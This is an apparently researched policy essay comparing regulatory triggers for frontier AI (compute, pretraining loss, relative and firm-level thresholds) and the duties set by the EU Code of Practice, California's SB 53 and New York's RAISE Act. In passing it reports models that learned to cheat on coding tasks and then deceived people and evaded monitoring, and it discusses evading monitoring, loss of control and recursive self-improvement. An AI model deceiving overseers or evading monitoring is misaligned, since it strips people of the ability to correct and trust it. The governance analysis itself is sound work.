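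According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reported on 22 November 2026 that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The OpenAI post proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees soon stressed that this was not yet a specific proposal.

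One clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that it accounts for more efficient pretraining, which lets a model reach a lower loss with the same number of operations. Developers can also watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop before they reach the limit.

OpenAI's models could soon reach a loss of 0.70. Cotra and Denain calculate that the models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

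Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit could also stop the wrong model, since GPT-4.5 would have reached it before the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's figures, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, and a limit set a little below GPT-4's loss would have done almost nothing to slow them.

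The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can game the loss figure. To stay within a loss limit, a developer can change its training methods so that the measured loss rises while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily do it by sabotaging its score on a particular set of texts.

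The third is the push towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The Chinese blog post *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic finding, from November 2025, that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

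In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica adds that developers could use the time to find better training methods, in which case some of the delay would disappear once the limit was lifted.

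Regulators would also have to make loss figures comparable across companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. One company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, so the first model has a loss of 0.76 per token and the second about 0.58. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim, so a limit based on loss per token would apply to Anthropic first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because each company currently measures loss on its own private code, and text that regulators publish can end up in training data.

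Kaplan wants developers to track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems right, because a sudden fall in loss is a good reason for a regulator to look at a model early, but a flat loss doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Triggers relative to the frontier

Lawmakers can tie a trigger to the most advanced models at the time instead of a fixed level, so that it doesn't need amending as the frontier moves. The AI Act already does this in its definition of "high impact capabilities", which are measured against the most advanced models. It could do the same with compute, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

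A drawback of setting the cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run is that a developer's duties depend on its competitors' runs, which are often secret. The law would cover a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations if the largest run so far used 3 × 10^26, which is Nesov's guess for an early version of Claude Fable, because the cutoff would be 3 × 10^25. It wouldn't cover the same model if the largest run used 10^27, Sacks's figure for the leading models, because the cutoff would be 10^26. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a new cutoff every quarter, but it would also need figures from Chinese developers, who might refuse.

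Lawmakers would also have to decide whether unreleased models count toward the frontier. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 scores well above anything the company sells. If that model sets the cutoff, the law might cover none of the models that the public can use. A developer could exploit this by training one very large model for internal use, which would raise the cutoff above the smaller models it releases.

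Under a relative trigger, a model can also stop being covered by the law without becoming any safer. Relative triggers therefore suit duties meant to give regulators early warning of new capabilities better than they suit safeguards against biological weapons.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a trigger other than training compute on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for frontier AI legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the speed limit as a waiting period before a company can use a "significantly more capable" frontier model to improve the next one. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

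Amodei's plan describes its trigger in words but sets the required wait as a number of days. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

"Significantly more capable" is vague about both the size of the improvement and the model to compare with. Suppose a regulator reads "significantly" as eight points on Anthropic's index and compares each model with the one before. Claude 3.6 Sonnet was three points above 3.5, and 3.7 was seven points above 3.6, so neither would have triggered a wait, even though 3.7 was ten points above 3.5. A developer could avoid the wait indefinitely by improving its models in small steps. Comparing each new model with the last one that triggered a wait would prevent this.

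Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter on this point because it applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", however slightly. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

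The number of days would stay effective for longer than most fixed thresholds, however. If a company takes 180 days to produce each generation of models, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. If AI shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it by up to 47%. The actual delay would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model. But the rule would constrain companies more as development sped up, which is when Amodei wants it to.

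The wording would be harder to enforce. The wait begins when training ends, so the company has to judge how capable the model is before it has finished testing it. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security research, but some of that research also makes models more capable, so the company has to judge what qualifies. Outside evaluators could check both judgements, but the public might learn little about the evaluators' reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

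### Triggers on the firm

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier developers as companies, much as financial regulators supervise banks, rather than model by model. Their rules would cover a company that, for example, spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from what a company does before any release, including how it guards its research secrets and uses its models internally. METR found that AI may be almost doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and a law that applied only to released models would not address this.

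If the trigger is a company's spending or revenue, the company measures the figure and an auditor checks it. Both figures are available before the company trains its next model, and neither depends on how it divides compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company could still stay under the threshold by moving research into a subsidiary or a partner firm, so the law would have to add up spending across the group.

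Revenue is easier to define than research spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem of definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They assume that companies will relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. The simplest definition they consider counts everything an AI company does. That would be crude but probably good enough for a trigger, which only has to identify large developers.

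Spending thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent an estimated $433m on compute in 2023, so a trigger of $1bn in compute spending would not have covered it that year. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending $1bn on compute and infrastructure roughly every nine days. A fixed amount can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as a compute threshold does.

Company triggers fail most seriously when a small company builds a dangerous model. With R1, DeepSeek came close to the American leaders using far less compute, though a wealthy hedge fund backed it. Company triggers also cover every harmless model a large developer makes, unless the duties allow lighter treatment of those models.

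### One model under every trigger

This example uses a hypothetical model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations that matches the best available models at hacking but is otherwise unremarkable. That amount of compute is realistic for a leading model, given the Anthropic disclosure that 机器之心 reported. The hypothetical model's developer has annual revenue of $5bn and spends $3bn a year on AI research. The model's pretraining loss is 0.78, and its cyber time horizons match those of the best models in AISI's study. The $1bn, eight-hour and 0.70 cutoffs below are also chosen for illustration.

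| Trigger | Covered? | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 (EU) | Yes, by presumption | Before training |
| Training compute above 10^26 (California, New York) | No | Before training |
| Cyber time horizon above 8 hours, tested with 2.5 million tokens | No, about 2 hours | After training |
| The same, tested with 50 million tokens | Yes, about 14 hours | After training |
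| Pretraining loss below 0.70 | No | During pretraining |
| Compute within a factor of ten of the largest run | Yes if that run used 3 × 10^26; no if it used 10^27 | Once competitors' figures are known |
| Capabilities that match the most advanced models | Yes if hacking alone is enough; otherwise no | After training |
| "Significantly more capable" than earlier models (Amodei's wait) | Probably not, since it only matches them | After training |
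| Developer spends over $1bn a year on AI research | Yes | Before training |
| Developer's revenue exceeds $500m | Yes | Before training |

If a start-up with 30 employees had built the same model, only the last two answers would change to no. The model would be just as useful to a hacker, and the start-up would probably have weaker security. If the large company had used 5 × 10^25 operations on a harmless translation model, the compute and company triggers would still cover it, but the hacking test would not.

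How lawmakers combine triggers matters as much as which ones they choose. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue tests, which spares small companies but also leaves out dangerous models when only one test is met. In the EU, either the compute presumption or a Commission designation is enough. Requiring only one trigger covers more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones.

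Lawmakers can lessen that drawback by extending Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter. Compute or research spending would trigger early duties, such as notifying the regulator and protecting the weights, and later test results would determine the safeguards. The imagined developer would have to secure its model from the start, and a cyber test with a generous token allowance would determine what it had to do before release. The start-up would also be subject to the early duties if the compute threshold were 10^25, but not if it were 10^26.

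## How the EU Code of Practice gives meaning to "appropriate" and "proportionate"

Once the 10^25 presumption or a Commission designation brings a model under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, its developer owes four duties under Article 55(1), which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reprints. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
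- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable models
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks, but it doesn't qualify that duty with a word like "appropriate" or specify how far a risk must be reduced. The phrase "appropriate measures" comes from Recital 114, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. Article 56 limits the duty indirectly, by providing for codes of practice whose measures must be proportionate to the risks. A developer can't tell from either article whether, say, a filter on hacking questions is enough for its new model. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and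 Security chapter had to turn these few lines into something a company could follow.

Developers can show compliance without signing the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, but CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and that a developer still has to deal with risks for which the Code has no specific measure. The Act's general wording therefore still applies to those risks.

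### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean in the Code

The glossary in the European Commission's final text of July 2025 distinguishes two levels of quality. Best practice is what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best methods at the time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art, or more innovative than either.

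A recital narrows this choice. Developers will often have to use "at least the state of the art" if a less advanced method can't conclusively rule out the risk. Suppose most developers check for biological weapons risk with a written exam, while a few research groups have started supervised laboratory trials with novices. A developer whose model does very badly on the exam can stop there. If the model does well, the exam can't rule out the risk, so the developer probably needs to run the trial. The developer must also record why it chose one method over another, in case the AI Office asks.

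The chairs changed their minds about who decides what the state of the art is. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a state-of-the-art test was one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best, which excluded benchmarks that had become too easy. The third draft's definition took account of industry consensus and AI Office guidance, but the final definition does not refer to anyone's opinion. This makes it harder for developers to weaken the requirement by agreeing among themselves, although they still influence it because they do much of the research at the forefront. It also leaves the AI Office as the only body a developer can ask what the term requires.

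The definition of "appropriate" includes suitability and necessity but omits the requirement that a measure's burden not be excessive, which was among the chairs' drafting principles in all three drafts. The final recital on proportionality compares effort with the size of the risk, especially for the level of detail in documents and reports. Cost is an explicit consideration mainly for small and medium-sized companies, which can, for example, submit less detailed reports. A large developer that thinks a safeguard is necessary but too expensive would therefore get little help from the glossary and would have to argue from Article 56 or the general EU principle of proportionality.

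Two other recitals limit how little a developer can do. Under the precautionary principle, missing or poor data is not a reason to ignore a risk, and developers should extrapolate from current trends when they decide which risks to consider. If each new model has been better at hacking than the last, a developer shouldn't wait for a successful attack before considering hacking a risk. Under the recital on interpretation, readers must interpret every measure in light of its purpose, because AI changes so quickly. Reading the rule by its purpose would have let the tired passenger stay in Fuller's railway station, but in the Code this approach will mostly work against developers, because the stated purpose is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Readers of the chapter must also follow any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the office can update the meaning of a measure without amending the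 text.

### From the safety framework to the decision to release

The chapter requires a developer to approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the Act's conditions, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The developer then identifies the model's risks, which must include these four: loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can include a probability and a sum in euros, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

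The most important choice comes under Measure 4.1, where the developer states how much risk it will accept. It must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. The developer decides where the tiers lie, as long as it can justify them. The first draft listed "What will those tiers of severity be?" as an open question, and the second called for a common scale for all developers where possible. The final text has no such scale, so two developers could put equally dangerous models in different tiers and both have frameworks that meet the formal requirements.

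The developer must also leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. Suppose, as an invented example, that its limit is for no more than 30% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help, and 22% succeed in its trial. If the success rate with earlier models was 1.5 times what the developer's trials had predicted, the true figure may be 33%, which is over the limit. The Code requires developers to consider both the accuracy of similar past assessments and the chance that a test failed to bring out everything the model can do. It doesn't say how wide the margin should be. The third draft asked developers to try to express the margin as a number, but the final text requires only that it be "appropriate".

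Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable in this assessment. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. This works like a rule, but whether it applies depends on the developer's judgement, made using its own criteria.

The chapter gives examples of safeguards against misuse, such as filtering the model's outputs, training it to refuse requests, or limiting access to vetted users. None of these is compulsory, but the safeguards must be appropriate, and "sufficiently robust" when people try to get around them. The chairs explained in the second draft that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive".

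The Code's security measures instead pair each objective with a default way to achieve it. For instance, to prevent unauthorised access to stored weights, a developer should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security. The developer can use another method if it achieves the same objective. This is a good compromise where the objective is clear and only the method is likely to change. But a developer doesn't have to take any of these measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing a dangerous open model would therefore also remove the security requirements for weaker closed ones, as under the withdrawn US AI Diffusion rule.

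The requirements for testing are mostly open-textured. Appendix 3 requires tests whose results are accurate, apply outside the laboratory, and can be reproduced. The developer must normally involve independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, but does not set it as a minimum.

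| Step | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Approve at least two weeks before release | Whether it is "state-of-the-art" |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, with at least one tier not yet reached | Where the tiers lie and which risks are acceptable |
| Tests | Report at least five random samples from each relevant test | Which tests to run and how much effort to put in |
| Safeguards | Default methods for security only | Whether they are "sufficiently robust" |
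| Model report | Send to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith | Whether the reasons for release are convincing |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | What the developer should do about the incident |

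The fixed requirements mostly concern what a developer must tell the AI Office and by when. Schuett and colleagues recommended much the same division, with specific rules for reporting and general duties for testing and safeguards.

### When a developer has to reconsider

The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. A developer might write that its model is safe to release because it can't break into a well-defended network. If a new tool later enables the model to do so, the developer must redo the assessment and update the report. If the developer made the change itself, it must finish both before releasing the change. A near miss with a similar model and a big improvement in test methods are also grounds for an update. Listing these conditions is a better protection against going out of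 date than anything in the compute threshold, but it depends on the developer choosing conditions that it would notice and admit had occurred.

Developers must also attach a changelog to every update of the framework, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework has changed. This makes it harder to relax a framework little by little, because the AI Office can compare later versions with the first. The public may not be able to do so, because developers publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

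To avoid repetition, the chapter allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and there must be no other reason to expect materially greater risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation, the regular report updates and the published summary.

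The third draft offered a similar concession only for models made directly from the earlier one, e.g. by fine-tuning or distillation. The chairs warned then that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final version drops that condition, though it adds tests of the specific dangerous capability. It also lets developers disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk, and these could add up. If each of five successive models is 2% better than its predecessor and then becomes the reference for the next, the last is about 10% better than the original reference model, and the Code may not have required an outsider to evaluate any of the five. The AI Office could use the recital on interpretation to make a good argument against such a chain, but the Code has no numerical limit that would stop it.

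### The indicators that the chairs removed

The chairs originally wanted many more numbers in the Code. The second draft divided it into commitments, measures and "key performance indicators", and most of the indicators had a target. For instance, one target was for large developers to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and another was for 80% of the tests for the highest risk tier to be state of the art.

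The indicator that attracted the most criticism concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. For the highest risk tiers, a developer would have spent 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest project unrelated to safety. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called this overly prescriptive and argued that a quota of hours would lock in current methods when developers should be automating them. It made a similar complaint about the security measures and asked for broader aims, with the detail left to technical standards.

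The chairs agreed about the indicators. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, so the indicators lasted less than three months. techUK (2025), a British trade association, called their removal one of the major changes. The chairs usually explained it by saying that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a developer could meet the letter of a target while missing its point.

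The quota of engineering hours shows how easy that would have been. A developer whose largest ordinary project took 40,000 hours would have had to spend 30,000 hours on elicitation. It could have cut this to 15,000 by splitting the project into two equal parts. A developer that built AI agents to test its models overnight might have missed the quota even if its tests were far better than its competitors'. The chairs added that the quota didn't suit the way many developers organise their work and "would not be sufficient either".

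This episode is weaker evidence against numerical duties than it looks. A quota that a company can halve by reorganising its projects is a bad rule from the start, even if AI doesn't change. Only the point about automation concerns a rule becoming outdated. Nobody applied the indicators before they were removed, so their removal reflects a plausible prediction about how developers would behave.

The wording on elicitation changed in every version:

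| Version | Quality required | How a developer would know it had done enough |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Best-in-class" | No test given |
| Second draft, December 2024 | State of the art | It uses the best-known combination of techniques, and spends 75% as many engineering hours as on its largest non-safety project (33% for lower risk tiers) |
| Third draft, March 2025 | State of the art, in proportion to the risk | It finds the upper limit of the model's abilities and matches realistic attackers |
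| Final Code, July 2025 | "At least" state of the art | At a minimum, it matches the relevant attackers and the tools that users are likely to give the model |

The final version is better than the quota because it measures the developer's effort against that of the people who might misuse the model. If hackers start running models for ten times as long, the developer has to test for longer too, without any change to the Code. The weakness is that a developer must find out what attackers can do, and may learn this only after an attack.

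The first two drafts required developers to repeat their tests at least every six months while a model was in use. The third draft replaced this with flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work. The final Code restored the six-month interval. Developers must reassess their most capable models and update the report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe. The chairs were right to treat this interval differently from the quota, because a developer can't easily game it and, like the yearly framework review, it doesn't depend on the developer noticing a problem.

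### Did the chairs avoid the hard choices?

Removing the indicators didn't satisfy the industry. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another submission, still called parts of the text "overly complex, inflexible". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, instead thought the safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft" and that the range of risks had become too narrow. For example, large-scale illegal discrimination was a compulsory risk in the second draft but isn't in the final Code.

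Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* (2025) criticized the wording, counting the word "appropriate" 107 times in the third draft's safety and security section. It objected that officials at the AI Office would decide what the word means, and that they might be less sensible than the chairs. Its main example is a test of whether a model can plan and order the parts for a nuclear fusor, a small device that fuses atoms. The Code doesn't specify whether the developer should stop training if 6 out of 100 copies of the model succeed, or if 60 do.

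Inference Magazine was more worried that officials would keep pausing training for ever longer tests than that companies would get away with too little, which is the usual concern about vague duties. It compared the Code to radiation protection, where it blamed words such as "prudent" for British limits it considered a hundred times too strict. But it conceded that more specific answers might "lock in an incorrect regime", and that officials could be lenient under American pressure.

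The chairs had good reason to be vague about testing methods. In early 2025 nobody knew how best to test a model for deception or for help with long, practical tasks, and any method they prescribed would probably have been out of date within a year. They had much less reason to let each developer set its own risk tiers. Of all the parts of the duty, the tiers would have gone out of date most slowly, because how much harm society should tolerate is a political question, and better AI doesn't make the answer obsolete. The chairs could have said, for example, that no developer may release a model that lets an untrained person make a biological weapon, and left the choice of test open.

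### The same Code in April and December 2026

AI models' progress in hacking during 2026 shows how much the requirements of an unchanged text can vary over time. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. That network was well defended and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

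Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a model in April that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and another in December that is as good at it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The July 2025 text would require roughly the following.

| Step | April | December |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | The model can take over a small, weak network, so the framework needs a higher tier, such as a well-defended one | The model has reached that tier too, so the developer must define another, such as a network whose staff fight back |
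| Tests | The small network is still a useful test | The small network is too easy, and the developer needs harder ones |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters may be enough | The developer probably also has to limit hacking help to vetted users, at least at first |
| Security of the weights | Protection against criminals and insiders | Perhaps protection against foreign intelligence services as well |
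| Reports | Report by release; five days for a serious breach | The same |

The developer would also have to reconsider its April model. If that model was still one of its most capable in October, a six-monthly update was due. The institute's harder network might be a reason to update the assessment sooner, since better test methods can undermine an old assessment.

These demands grew in eight months without anyone amending the Code. The abandoned quota would have required the same 75% of engineering hours in April and December. A rule that named the small network as the official test would have been useless by December, because the test couldn't distinguish a model that just passed from one that could do much more. Enforcement also changed. Developers already owed the duties in April, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

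The table is one reading of the Code, and readers could disagree with it, starting with what the December result shows. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. One reader might conclude that the test overstates the danger to a real company, which has security staff. Another might reply that developers must add a safety margin for abilities that tests miss, and that many companies have nobody watching their network at night.

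Suppose a competitor has already released an equally good model. The Code describes the cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and lists other models on the market among the things a developer can consider. On one reading, the second release lowers the barriers very little, so lighter safeguards are proportionate. On another, the earlier release doesn't justify lighter safeguards, because otherwise every developer could point to its competitors and only the first would need strong ones. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better, but the wording gives the first some support.

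They could also disagree about whether a filter is "sufficiently robust". If a filter stops 99 out of 100 attempts and each attempt costs $168, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about $16,800 on average for each success, which a criminal group can easily afford. A defender of the filter would answer that the developer will notice the blocked attempts and close the account long before the hundredth. Whether the filter is appropriate then depends on how quickly the developer closes accounts and how easily the attacker can open new ones, and the Code sets no figure for either.

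The last disagreement is over a definition that contains numbers. Developers must protect their weights at least against an outside group "roughly comparable to" ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1m to spend. If such a group could use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts at $168 each. Someone who reads the definition as ten people with whatever tools they can buy would say the required level of security has risen sharply since 2025, while someone who reads it as a fixed level of skill would say the minimum hasn't changed and is now too low. The rest of the measure supports higher security on either reading, because developers must also plan for other attackers they expect and consider what their own models can do.

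## How developers' own practice sets the level of care

A regulator deciding whether a safeguard is "appropriate" or "sufficiently robust" needs something to compare it with, and the obvious choice is what other developers do. Courts often judge reasonable care this way. It works well for drivers, because one careless driver can't change what millions of others do. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each one helps set the level of care it will have to meet.

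Suppose five developers have filters that block 99, 98, 97, 95 and 90 out of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a regulator accepts any filter as good as the middle one. The required level is 97. If the middle developer saves money by letting its filter slip to 96, the level falls to 96 and the developer still complies. The two best developers can then slip to 96 as well, and after that any one of the three can lower the level to 95 by slipping again. None of the three has broken the law, and the law has not been amended. If the regulator compared everyone with the best developer instead, the level would start at 99, but that developer alone could lower it. The level can also rise. If the middle developer improved from 97 to 98, the two below it would have to reach 98 too.

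The EU's Code of Practice often asks for more than best practice, but its drafters started from what companies were already doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft relied so heavily on existing company practice that it would do more to help firms comply than to raise standards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California and New York as well as for the AI Act. Building on company practice was sensible when companies knew far more than legislators, but it meant that the regulated firms had chosen the initial level of care.

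### From reasonable care to keeping promises

California first considered a duty that did not depend on what companies promised. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, required a developer to have "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. In August 2024, legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care".

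Reasonable assurance depends on the evidence about the model, while reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. If no developer can show that a model is safe enough, then under reasonable assurance no developer may release it. Under reasonable care, a developer that did everything a careful company would do can release the model even if serious doubts remain.

The amendment therefore made other companies' behaviour more important, and the final bill made this explicit. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. The comparison would not have been conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry's protocols inadequate.

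SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves much less for a court to decide. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Inside Global Tech (2025) lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer checks its safeguards before release, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. For the most part, the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard.

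Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every model, and another promises to "consider outside testing where useful". Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public faces the same risk from both.

New York moved in the same direction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, drops that ban and instead requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

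| Law | Main duty | Who sets the level of care | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | A court, partly by comparing developers | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Don't deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court | $10m, then $30m |
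| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | $1m, then $3m |

The best argument for the newer laws is that legislators didn't know enough in 2025 to write anything stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and the state checks what they claim. Even a weak framework is useful under this approach, because legislators can see that it is weak. But this argument supports SB 53 only as a temporary arrangement, and the law sets no date by which the legislature must replace companies' promises with minimum requirements.

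### What counts as a breach

A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the last amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1m on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

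A developer can also avoid a breach by changing its framework before it acts. It must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has tested the law with two sets of complaints about OpenAI. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with a high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report released with the model, so it was clarifying its own rule as it applied it.

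Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A judge could read a safety framework the same way, which would give developers a reason to write clearly. But SB 53 doesn't require judges to do so, and no court appears to have ruled on the complaint.

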